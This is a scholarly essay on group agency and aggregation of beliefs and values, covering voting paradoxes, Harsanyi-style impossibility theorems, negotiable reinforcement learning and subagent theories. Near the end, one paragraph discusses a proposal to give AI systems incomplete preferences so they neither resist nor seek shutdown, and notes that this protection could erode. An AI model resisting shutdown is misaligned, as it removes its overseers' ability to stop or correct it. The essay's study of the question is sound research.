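An aggregate attitude summarises the members' attitudes, for example as a majority opinion or an average, and it depends on the method used. The average of P's and M's ideal days is 7 hours, or 8 if M is counted twice, and neither number has to affect what the hybrid does. Even people who have never met can have an aggregate attitude, such as teenagers' tastes as measured by a poll.

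A common attitude is one that every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe the others hold, and so on. Such attitudes help people act together. List cites Mackie's account of how a campaign in China ended foot-binding. Parents pledged in public not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so each family knew that others had given up the practice too.

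False beliefs about other people can have a similar effect. Students tend to think their peers are more comfortable with heavy drinking than they are, so the drinking may continue even though many of them privately dislike it. In an extreme case, a group could behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has. The members' mistaken beliefs about each other would be enough to explain this, without assuming a group agent.

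A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent. For List, an agent is any system that has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and can act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. The people who happen to be in Times Square have no corporate attitudes, because nothing organises them into such a system, but a company or a supreme court may have them. The definition does not require any member to share the group's beliefs or goals. List and Pettit's main argument that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' comes from a puzzle about voting.

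### The discursive dilemma

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes an employee-owned company. The employees have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do this only if the danger is serious, the protection would be effective and they could each bear the loss. Three employees judge as follows.

| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
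|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee is consistent, but the majority accepts all three premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

Under a premise-based procedure, the employees vote on the three premises and accept the conclusion that follows. They then give up a pay rise that all of them would have voted to keep. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote directly on the pay rise and keep it, but the majority's views on the premises contradict the decision. They could also restore consistency by rejecting one of the premises. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question or keep its own views consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both.

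The dilemma can also develop over time. A club may vote in January to freeze its fees and in March to repair its roof. If cancelling the summer party is then the only way to pay for the roof, the two votes commit the club to cancelling it, but in June a majority may still want the party.

### The impossibility theorem

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge several propositions that are logically connected, such as *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". As Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, explains, no rule for turning the members' judgements into group judgements can meet all of these conditions:

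- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of members' views, as long as each member is consistent and has a view on every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group's own views are always consistent, and it has a view on every proposition.
- Anonymity: all members count equally.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

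A group could give up collective rationality by taking a view only when a large majority agrees. With three propositions, a threshold of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency. Fewer than a third of the members then disagree with each of the group's views, so at least one member, whose own views are consistent, shares all three. But the group will often have no view. The three employees face four questions, so they would need more than three-quarters, which for them means unanimity. They would reject the pay cut but have no view on any of the premises.

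Universal domain is unnecessary if the members line up from left to right in the same order on every question, because the majority always agrees with the member in the middle. List and Pettit see no good reason to expect such an order. They also reject giving some members more weight, which they consider undemocratic and likely to waste what the other members know. The remaining option is to relax systematicity, as in the premise-based procedure.

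Without systematicity, the group's view on one proposition can depend on what its members think about other propositions. Suppose employee A decides that the danger isn't serious after all. A majority now rejects the premise that it is serious, so under the premise-based procedure the group keeps its pay rise, even though nobody has changed their mind about the pay rise. List calls this holistic supervenience, meaning that the members' attitudes and other contributions, taken together, determine the group's attitudes, but their attitudes to a single proposition need not determine the group's attitude to it.

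The original votes also lead to opposite decisions under the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. List and Pettit conclude that we can't always explain a group's behaviour by looking for members who share its views, and that we have to treat some groups as forming views of their own.

### A decision both components oppose

We learn little about a hybrid from majority voting, because its two components form a majority only when they agree. But they can divide up the questions. For example, M might decide whether a plan will work and P whether it is permissible, and the hybrid would carry out any plan that passes both tests.

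| | Will it work? | Is it permissible? | Carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Yes | No | No |
| P | No | Yes | No |
| Hybrid | Yes, because M decides | Yes, because P decides | Yes |

The hybrid accepts both premises and acts, although neither component would have done so alone. A firm that asks its engineers whether a product is feasible and its lawyers whether it is legal could likewise launch the product even though both departments oppose the launch.

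This arrangement violates anonymity and systematicity, because M and P have unequal say on each question. Each component is decisive, since a "no" to its own question would have stopped the plan, but neither is successful. As in Sen's example of the unsigned report, the problem arises from giving each component its own domain.

Whether the hybrid has made a mistake depends on why M and P have these jobs. If M is the better judge of what works and P is the better judge of what is permissible, each should accept the other's answer. Both would then favour the plan, and the hybrid would only have done what its components would do if they pooled their knowledge. The disagreement lasts only if at least one component still trusts its own judgement about the other's question, which gives it a reason to answer its own question dishonestly.

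### Strategic voting

P can stop the plan by calling it impermissible, even though P thinks it is permissible. The hybrid then judges the plan workable but impermissible, which is M's view. If M lies instead and calls the plan unworkable, the hybrid ends up with P's view. Either lie alone gives both components the outcome they want, and the hybrid no longer holds a combination of views that both reject.

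Moen's case against group agents relies on members lying about their judgments when they vote. In the main example, a committee of three must decide whether to give an academic tenure, which requires being both a good researcher and a good teacher. The first member thinks the candidate is both. The second approves only of the research and the third only of the teaching. If everyone votes honestly, a premise-based procedure grants tenure against the wishes of two of the three members. But if those two care mainly about the decision, the second will vote against the research and the third against the teaching. The committee then refuses tenure, just as it would under a conclusion-based procedure.

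Moen argues that if the members care mainly about the reasons, the committee grants tenure under either procedure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the second and third members vote for tenure, against their own judgement, to protect the premises they accept. In both cases the members' preferences settle the outcome, and the procedure that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own makes no difference.

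This second half of the argument is less secure. The member who approves of the research but not the teaching can protect their judgement on the research only by letting the committee approve the teaching too. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which premise the committee would otherwise have rejected, so the procedure may still matter.

Moen also argues that strategic voting can give a group beliefs that no rational agent would hold. For example, a political party with three members will support cutting greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three premises, one of which is that emissions cause global warming. All three members believe this, but two of them oppose the cuts and vote against every premise so that the party will oppose them too. The party now denies something that all its members believe. An observer who takes the intentional stance expects an agent's beliefs to follow the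 evidence, so Moen concludes that we can understand the party only by looking at its members. This conclusion seems too quick, because an observer who assumes the party wants to avoid the cuts could easily predict the denial, much as we expect a gambler to play down his losses.

List and Pettit suggest two remedies for strategic voting. A group can choose a procedure that suits what its members care about. If they all care about the reasons, for example, a premise-based procedure gives them no incentive to lie. The group can also try to change what its members care about, perhaps by building a culture in which they approve of honest voting and disapprove of dishonest voting.

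Moen replies that under the first remedy the members' preferences still settle the outcome. The second would solve the problem if it made members want to vote honestly on every question. Moen accepts that the group would then control its own attitudes and that we would have to treat it as an agent. But social approval would produce this honesty only if members knew one another's real views and disapproved of lies that may give most of them what they want. List and Pettit also admit they find it hard to see how to bring about the right preferences.

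The objection therefore depends on what the members of a particular group want and know. In the hybrid, P thinks the plan won't work and may expect M to reject it for that reason, while M may expect P to reject it as impermissible. Each can then answer honestly, believing the other will stop the plan, and the hybrid carries it out. Strategic voting would prevent this only if at least one of them suspected the other disagreed.

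The objection also assumes that groups, unlike people, are made up of agents. Moen acknowledges in *Redundant Group Agency* that if individuals also consist of several agents and we can still treat them as agents, we might be justified in treating groups the same way. Moen defends the distinction, but theorists who model a mind as a committee of subagents would dispute it.

### Whether groups are rational

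Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the aggregation results but draws a different conclusion from List and Pettit. These results imply that the intentions we ascribe to groups can't all be both rational and derived from the members' attitudes by a rule. List and Pettit give up the rule to keep the rationality, whereas Flanagan does the reverse.

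Flanagan's reason is that we learn about people's intentions and groups' intentions differently. A person can tell us what she intends, so we don't need to know what her neurons are doing. But a group can't speak for itself, and its spokesperson has no direct access to a group mind. To find out what a court has decided, we count the judges' votes and apply the court's rule. The intentions we can identify this way must follow a rule, so some won't fit the group's beliefs.

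Legal practice gives this some support. Dissenting in a 1949 US Supreme Court case, Justice Felix Frankfurter complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". People still treat such results as the court's decisions, even when the majority's views on the reasons don't support them. We seem to require less consistency of groups than of people, but Flanagan doesn't claim that groups are completely irrational. We would hesitate to ascribe an intention to a group that preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

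On List's account, the court could still be an agent. People commit fallacies and make inconsistent choices without ceasing to be agents, and a group can have similar local lapses. If a group's behaviour as a whole makes no sense, List would say that the group isn't an agent at all, rather than an irrational one.

Flanagan's claim about evidence is also less convincing for goals than for single decisions. An observer may not be able to tell what a court has just decided by watching its behaviour, but can use the disturbance test to find out which hours a hybrid maintains, even without knowing the rule that combines P's and M's views.

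### A group goal or only a group judgement

The voting examples show at most that a group can reach a judgement its members reject. The employees already agree on what would justify giving up the pay rise, and the group differs from them only in judging that the plan meets this standard. In the hybrid, M judges whether a plan "will work", which assumes that the plan has a purpose. The rule for combining M's and P's answers doesn't supply that purpose.

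Unlike a system pursuing a goal, the two-question rule also doesn't look for another plan when an approved one fails. It only passes or rejects the next plan it receives. M could search for new plans until one passed. The hybrid would then look persistent, but what it kept pursuing would depend on what M was searching for.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives an argument for group agency that doesn't depend on voting. If our best explanation of something's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. For example, economists explain firms as maximising profit, and some international relations scholars explain states as rational players with their own objectives. Disagreement among members doesn't undermine the argument, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

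List applies the same definition of an agent to AI systems and suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, because both involve goal-directed agents other than individual humans. Philosophers have also begun to consider groups that contain both people and AI systems. At the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* workshop in 2025, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether such a group agent can be blameworthy.

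To tell whether a group has a goal its members lack, it is better to ask whether we need to ascribe that goal to the group than whether its vote differs from its members' votes. For example, a trust might hold money that its founder, now dead, left to maintain a lighthouse. The trustees all think the lighthouse is useless and would rather fund a school, but they follow the founder's instructions. They replace the lamp when a storm breaks it, and they find another supplier when theirs closes. The trust keeps the lighthouse working, although none of the trustees personally has that goal.

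Moen could reply that the trustees' own goals, such as obeying the law and keeping their positions, explain everything they do. These goals explain why the trustees follow the instructions, but to predict what the trustees will do after the next storm, an observer also has to know what the instructions are for. New trustees with different private motives would also repair the lamp if they followed the instructions.

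A group can therefore have a goal its members lack, at least in the sense that the intentional stance requires. The trust has such a goal because its members follow instructions and roles regardless of their personal preferences, and they don't need to vote. P and M have no such instructions for their working day. When the hybrid works 8 hours because M proposes and P can veto, we can explain the result by P's ideal, M's ideal, the default and the bargaining rules, without attributing a separate goal to the hybrid.

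## Combining two sets of beliefs and values into one

The hybrid's 8-hour day needs no goal beyond P's and M's. P and M might still want to give the hybrid its own goals, based on both of theirs, so that it could decide new questions without more bargaining. Economists and decision theorists usually require such a composite agent to maximise expected utility and to meet the Pareto condition, under which the composite prefers one option to another whenever every component does. Both requirements are easy to meet when the components have the same beliefs, but they usually conflict when those beliefs differ.

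### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered individuals who maximise expected utility and agree on the probability of everything. He proved that if a composite also maximises expected utility, and is indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. For the hybrid this means

u(x) = w_P · u_P(x) + w_M · u_M(x)

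plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Respecting shared strict preferences as well rules out negative weights.

The composite is indifferent between two gambles whenever P and M both are, so its score for a gamble can depend only on P's score and M's score. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, P's score for the coin toss is the average of its scores for the two gambles, and the same is true of M and of the composite. The rule that combines P's and M's scores into the composite's score must therefore preserve averages, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) does that.

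The composite chooses a working day of h hours to maximise −w_P|h − 4| − w_M|h − 10|. Between 4 and 10 hours, each extra hour lowers this sum by w_P and raises it by w_M. The composite chooses 4 hours if P has the larger weight and 10 if M does, so a component with 51% of the weight gets its ideal day. With equal weights, every day from 4 to 10 hours is equally good. If P's and M's losses instead grew with the square of the distance from their ideals, the composite would choose the weighted average of the two ideals, which is 7 hours at equal weights.

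The theorem does not determine the weights, which have no meaning until the units of each utility function are fixed, because doubling all of M's utilities and halving its weight leaves every choice the same. Harsanyi saw the result as support for utilitarianism. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, calls this debatable, since a utility function of this kind may not measure anyone's well-being. Richard Ngo, who theorizes about agents made of smaller agents, objects to summing utilities at all. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a composite that violates the Pareto condition only slightly still has a utility function that is nearly a weighted sum.

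### Why the midpoint fails

In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish considered two agents who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but agree that some outcome is better than another. They showed that if a composite has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and respects every strict preference the two agents share, it must copy one of them exactly. These are called the autocratic solutions.

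In their example, one agent gives an event a probability of 0.1 and values a middling outcome at 0.1, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The other agent's figures are 0.3 and 0.4. Let P be the first agent and M the second, let the event be a merger at the hybrid's employer, and let the outcomes be nothing, a bonus and a promotion. P then considers a bonus as good as a 10% chance of promotion, and M considers it as good as a 40% chance. The employer offers two contracts.

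- Contract A pays a bonus if there is a merger, and otherwise gives a 5% chance of promotion.
- Contract B gives a 50% chance of promotion if there is a merger, and otherwise nothing.

| | Probability of merger | Value of bonus | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| M | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.155 | 0.150 |
| Midpoint | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

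P and M both prefer A, but a composite halfway between them prefers B. P chooses A because it thinks a merger is unlikely, so what the contract offers without one matters most. M chooses A because it likes a bonus almost as much as an even chance of promotion. The composite thinks a merger is more likely than P does and likes the bonus less than M does, so both reasons together are too weak to make it choose A.

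Other compromises fail too. Harsanyi's reasoning still applies, so the composite's score for each contract must be a weighted average of P's and M's scores. If P and M are both indifferent between two contracts, adding a tiny chance of promotion to either one makes both prefer it, so respecting their strict preferences is enough to make the composite indifferent as well. Let *w* be P's weight and 1 − *w* be M's.

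- A contract that pays a promotion if there is a merger fixes the composite's probability of a merger: q = 0.1w + 0.3(1 − w).
- A guaranteed bonus fixes the value of a bonus: v = 0.1w + 0.4(1 − w).
- A contract that pays a bonus if there is a merger is worth 0.01 to P and 0.12 to M, so the composite must value it at 0.01w + 0.12(1 − w). But an agent with probability q and value v would value it at qv.

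The last two figures differ by 0.06w(1 − w), which is zero only if *w* is 0 or 1. The 0.06 is the gap between P's and M's probabilities multiplied by the gap between the values they place on a bonus. If P and M agreed on either the probability or the value, the two figures would be equal for any weight.

### Autocrats and dictators

An autocratic solution concerns one pair of agents with particular beliefs and values, whereas the strict preferences of Arrow's dictator prevail for every combination of rankings. A rule could therefore produce an autocrat every time without having a dictator, because the hybrid could copy P in this case and M if their beliefs or values changed.

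Hylland and Zeckhauser had already proved, in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979), a result about rules that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. If such a rule respects unanimous beliefs and always yields Pareto-optimal decisions, one member dictates the group's beliefs. Seidenfeld and his colleagues don't assume that beliefs and values are combined separately. The economist Philippe Mongin extended the impossibility to larger groups in 1995. Under suitable technical conditions, a group that respects its members' shared strict preferences must have one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under a stronger version of the Pareto condition, no combined agent is possible.

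Given these theorems, P and M have three main alternatives to an autocrat. They can discount some of their agreements, leave some options unranked, or let the weights change over time.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting and prefers it to calling it off. But fighting is better for a duelist only if his chance of winning is above 83%, and that can't be true of both. If the composite averages their utilities, a duel is worth −2 whoever wins, compared with 0 for calling it off.

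In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay dating from 1997, Mongin (2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do but have conflicting reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end a way of life they dislike, while others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave a way of life they love intact. Mongin argues that a planner isn't bound by this agreement, because the planner has only the citizens' reasons to go on and those reasons conflict.

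Gilboa and his co-authors therefore apply the Pareto condition only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the options' possible results. They prove that the composite's utilities are then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of their probabilities. The hybrid can now take the midpoint. It can prefer contract B without breaking the condition, which doesn't apply because P and M disagree about the merger.

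How much agreement to discount is a matter of judgement. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, proposes a milder restriction: an agreement counts if a single belief could justify it for everyone. No single belief would make both gentlemen want to fight, so their agreement does not count. But if P and M both gave the merger a probability of 0.1, both would still prefer contract A, so their agreement counts and the midpoint fails again.

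Discounting disagreements about probability is also not enough, because even shared beliefs can rest on different evidence. In an example adapted from Mongin, an urn holds 99 black balls and one white one. P and M each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and both draw the white one. Each assumes that the other probably drew black, so each gives a probability of only 1% to an even number of white draws. Any average of their probabilities is also 1%. But an observer who hears both probabilities can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The problem disappears if P and M tell each other what they saw before anyone combines their beliefs.

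When new information arrives, the group's decision can also depend on whether updating comes before or after averaging. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the gentlemen have different utilities, and the second may also have a better weapon. On average, they give a probability of 0.5 to the first being stronger, 0.1 to the second being stronger and 0.4 to the second having the better weapon. Their average utility is 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second does, so the group values a duel at −0.75. Both then learn that the second does not have a better weapon. If the group updates its averaged probabilities, the first gentleman's chance of winning rises to 0.83 and the duel is worth about 0.08, so the group should fight. If the gentlemen update separately and the group averages the results, the chance is 0.72 and the duel is worth −0.19, so it should not.

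A group can avoid this inconsistency by using geometric averages. With equal weights, it multiplies the two members' probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. The group then reaches the same beliefs whether its members combine their probabilities before or after learning something new. Dietrich proves that, except when there are exactly two possible states of the world, this is essentially the only way to combine beliefs if the group is to update consistently, change its views smoothly and keep its members' beliefs when those are identical. The group still combines utilities as a weighted sum.

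### Leaving some options unranked

If P and M could each veto the hybrid's preferences, as in the earlier example with two vetoers, the hybrid would satisfy the Pareto condition. But it would not rank 4 hours against 10 hours, and P and M need it to choose between those two options.

A less drastic approach is to let the composite rank all certain outcomes and be vague only about probabilities. Danan and colleagues studied this approach in 2016. Their agents consider a range of probabilities plausible and rank one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range. When the components' utilities are sufficiently diverse, the composite can respect unanimity and give weight to every component's utilities only if the components' ranges overlap. If P put the probability of the merger between 0.1 and 0.25 and M put it between 0.2 and 0.3, the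 hybrid could use the range from 0.2 to 0.25. If P's range stopped at 0.15, the hybrid would have to ignore either P's utilities or M's.

An overlap isn't enough when some probabilities seem more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that all the components must then share a most plausible probability distribution. If P found 0.20 the most plausible figure for the merger and M found 0.21, the hybrid would have to ignore either P or M, even if each took the other's figure seriously.

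Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, ask whether a composite should also respect its members' doubts. Under their condition, the composite may not judge one option at least as good as another unless at least one member is willing to. This reasonable-seeming condition causes trouble even when all members have the same range of probabilities.

In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other it is the reverse. Both think each state has a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, because the reform is worth 10 to each of them if the state that favors them has a probability of 0.8. But the reform's average utility is −20 in both states, so a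 composite that weights them equally would confidently keep the status quo. Ann and Bob share their doubt only because each is considering the opposite possibility. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, with sufficiently diverse utilities, a composite that respects such shared doubts can give weight to several members only if those members all assign the same exact probability, rather than a range, to each state.

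They then restrict the condition to options whose outcomes everyone ranks the same way. Suppose the reform is good for both politicians in one state and bad for both in the other, and is worthwhile only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann's range is now 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3, so neither can endorse the reform. Earlier work still allowed the composite to endorse it by adopting 0.8 as its only probability. The new condition requires that, for any choice of one probability from each member's range, the composite keep at least one weighted average of those probabilities. Since Ann considers 0.6 plausible and Bob 0.3, the composite has to keep some figure from 0.3 to 0.6, so it cannot endorse the reform. The composite's utilities are again a weighted sum, so P and M could both have a say, but the hybrid would leave many options unranked.

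### Weights that follow predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up the idea that the composite has a single set of beliefs. Two parties with different beliefs and utilities agree on a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. They want an efficient policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one of them, by that party's own beliefs, without being worse for the other. If the machine may also choose at random between policies, every efficient policy maximises

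w_P · E_P[u_P] + w_M · E_M[u_M]

for some weights, where E_P is an expectation under P's beliefs and E_M one under M's.

A party's expected utility adds up what it expects after each possible sequence of observations *o*, multiplied by the probability it gives to that sequence:

E_P[u_P] = Σ p_P(o) · E_P[u_P | o]

The policy can specify a separate response to each sequence. Once the machine has observed *o*, the best response is therefore the one that maximises

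w_P · p_P(o) · E_P[u_P | o] + w_M · p_M(o) · E_M[u_M | o]

Each party's weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability the party assigned to what the machine observed, given the machine's actions. If the parties have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

Suppose P and M start with equal weights, and at each step M assigns a probability of 0.9 to what the hybrid then observes, while P assigns it 0.6. M's weight relative to P's grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 per step. After five steps, M's weight is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times P's, so M has 7.6/8.6, or about 88%, of the total weight. After ten steps, it has about 98%.

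The merger example shows how this avoids the 1989 theorem. With equal weights, contract A scores (0.055 + 0.155)/2 = 0.105 and contract B scores 0.1, so the hybrid chooses A, as P and M both wish. If the merger happens, M's weight rises to 75%, because M thought it three times as likely as P did, and the hybrid values a bonus at 0.325. If it doesn't happen, M's weight falls to about 44% and the value is 0.23. Yet neither P nor M thinks a merger changes what a bonus is worth. Critch points out that such a policy behaves like a single agent who is unsure which party is right and assumes whoever is right about the facts is also right about what to value.

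Critch also interprets the shifting weights as a way of settling bets. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. A robot with shifting weights can give the whole cake to whoever is right, which a robot with fixed weights can't do. Under this bet, each expects a value of 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

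*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) builds a simple agent of this kind and studies its behaviour. Markets can have a similar effect. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in a Pareto-optimal economy, beliefs and patience alone determine which consumers survive in the long run. All else equal, consumers who learn the truth do better. This can fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't trade on every possible event.

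### When M predicts better

The result depends on strong assumptions. P and M must know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they must commit themselves to the policy in advance. Otherwise P would have good reason to reopen the agreement once P's weight had fallen to 12%, because its values wouldn't have changed. Efficiency also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that ignores P completely is efficient, so the weights have to come from bargaining, where the default matters again. Critch also notes that the parties may have reason to misreport their beliefs and utilities.

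If these conditions hold, M gains influence over the hybrid's goals by being better at prediction. The observations needn't be relevant to the decision, because P and M could bet on anything they disagree about. For example, M would gain more influence over P's working hours by predicting the weather better. With the utilities of the running example, the hybrid would switch to 10 hours after one step, when M's weight reaches 60%. If their utilities instead fell with the squared distance from their preferred hours, the working day would lengthen from 7 hours to 7.6 after one step and 9.3 after five.

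P would agree to this at the start only because it expected to predict better than M. Alice and Bob, for example, each expect to have 82% of the weight on average once the robot has seen the cake. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious. Whatever the probability of red, giving one person the whole cake yields a total of 30, while splitting it yields 40. The argument for shifting weights is therefore no stronger than the argument for letting two people who disagree about the facts bet with their future influence. The gentlemen's duel is efficient in the same sense, and a machine that gave the gentlemen equal weight would let them fight.

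If P knew that M was the better predictor, it wouldn't make the bet. It would adopt M's probabilities, and because they would then share beliefs, the weights wouldn't change. P therefore risks losing influence through Critch's result mainly if it is overconfident. But if P relies on M's probabilities, it has to trust M to report them honestly. If M told P that short days would probably get P fired, P might choose 10 hours without giving up any weight.

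## Theories of agents made of smaller agents

Some theorists think that a single person or AI system is made of subagents, which are parts that we can model as agents. Marvin Minsky popularised the idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In his example, a child playing with blocks has one part that builds towers and another that knocks them down. Neither part is intelligent by itself. If they conflict for too long, a rival activity such as eating replaces play.

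The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides a person by time instead. He found that people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Five days ahead, a reward of 50 is worth 50/6, or 8.3, while a reward of 100 that comes three days after it is worth 100/9, or 11.1. When the day arrives, the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger one only 25. So the person plans to wait for the larger reward but takes the smaller one when it becomes available. Ainslie treats the person's successive selves as bargaining with one another. If today's self gives in, it can expect later selves to give in too, so it risks losing a whole series of larger rewards, which can be enough to make it wait.

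### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts with an agent that has incomplete preferences. The agent prefers a pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to just one. If offered a swap between pepperoni and mushrooms, it keeps whichever it already has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap in either direction. Nobody can drain the first agent's money by charging a penny for each swap, because it refuses to swap, but no utility function over toppings describes its choices.

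A committee of two would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushrooms, and each could veto any trade. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. To find the members, we place the options in a space where the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. Each axis is one member's utility. The pizza example needs two axes, and more complicated preferences may need more.

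P and M already form a committee of this kind, and its decisions depend on the order of the offers. Suppose the hybrid is idle and is offered a 4-hour day and then a 7-hour day. It accepts the 4-hour day, and P vetoes the 7-hour day. If the offers come in the opposite order, it accepts the 7-hour day, and M vetoes the 4-hour day. Two identical hybrids can therefore work different hours, and each will refuse to switch.

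Wentworth gives financial markets as a real example. What a market as a whole will buy depends on how wealth is divided among its traders, who won't redistribute it voluntarily. He also guesses that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several negotiating optimisers rather than one. The committee argument can't establish this, because it is only about behaviour. A diner who refuses to swap toppings may lack the information or the time to compare them. The argument also covers only choices between outcomes that are sure to happen, and Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem.

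### Trading away vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell develop an argument by Nate Soares that the committee would gain by filling the gaps in its preferences. They use pizza toppings again, but the working-day example has the same structure. P and M both prefer 4 hours to 2, but their vetoes block any move between 7 hours and either 2 or 4.

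Suppose that in one year the hybrid gets 30 chances to lengthen a 2-hour day to 7 hours, and 60 chances to shorten a 7-hour day to 4. P vetoes every longer day and M vetoes every shorter one. They could instead sign a contract under which P accepts all 30 longer days and M accepts each shorter day with probability one half. The table shows how many hours closer to its ideal each component gets.

| Change | Number of days | P's gain | M's gain |
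|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours to 7 | 30 | −30 | +150 |
| 7 hours to 4 | About 30 | +90 | −90 |
| Total | | +60 | +60 |

The number of 7-hour days stays the same, while 30 days go from 2 hours to 4. The random element protects M, because if M accepted all 60 of the shorter days, it would lose 180 hours on them and end up 30 hours worse off than without a contract.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that as long as gaps like this remain, another contract could benefit every member, so the committee will end up behaving like a single utility maximiser unless bargaining breaks down. They acknowledge problems with the argument. It assumes that members consider only the current offer when they vote but look far ahead when they sign the contract. Members also have to agree on which offers to expect. In practice, a contract may not be worth making, and members who conceal what they want may never reach one.

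The argument is weaker for a single agent that merely has gaps in its preferences. Suppose the hybrid has a 2-hour day and knows that it will be offered 7 hours and then 4. A single agent that planned ahead wouldn't stay at 2 hours, because it could accept 7 and then switch to 4 without a contract. P would need a promise from M, because M could otherwise veto the switch to 4 and leave P with 7 hours. The difference matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they neither resist nor seek shutdown. If training or bargaining tends to fill the gaps in those preferences, this protection could disappear.

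### Coalitions that reward honesty

Richard Ngo also expects subagents to bargain, but he doubts that they should become a single utility maximiser. In his 2025 account of "coalitional agency", Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, it will give all the cake to whoever has more weight. With equal weights, it won't care who gets the cake, so the smallest bribe could sway it. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but a utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also have a reason to break the agreement.

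One objection is that Alice should agree to give all the cake to whichever of them is cheaper to supply, if she expects to be the cheaper one often enough. A weighted sum could also divide the cake between them if each extra slice were worth less than the last. Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers, but points out that the deal rewards Alice for lying about how much it costs to supply her, and that anyone who learns they will get no more cake has a reason to leave.

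Ngo therefore wants subagents to agree on a procedure that each does best by following honestly. Averaging the hours that the hybrid's components ask for doesn't qualify, because P can reduce the day from 7 hours to 5 by asking for 0 instead of 4. Ngo prefers rules like the one in which one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Alice can cut the cake into two pieces that she values equally, which guarantees her half by her own standards. Even this rule can reward cunning, because if Alice knows that Bob will take any piece with a cherry on it, she can put the cherry on a small piece and keep the larger one. If M could read P's preferences, it would have the same advantage whenever it did the cutting.

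For more complex agents, Ngo suggests prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to choose plans, and votes to combine values. One voting rule draws a ballot at random, so the hybrid would work 4 hours on half its days and 10 on the rest. If P's and M's losses grew with the square of the distance from their ideals, each would lose an average of 18 a day. If both voted for 7 hours instead, each would lose only 9. One drawback Ngo notes is that the prospect of such deals gives each side a reason to start with extreme demands.

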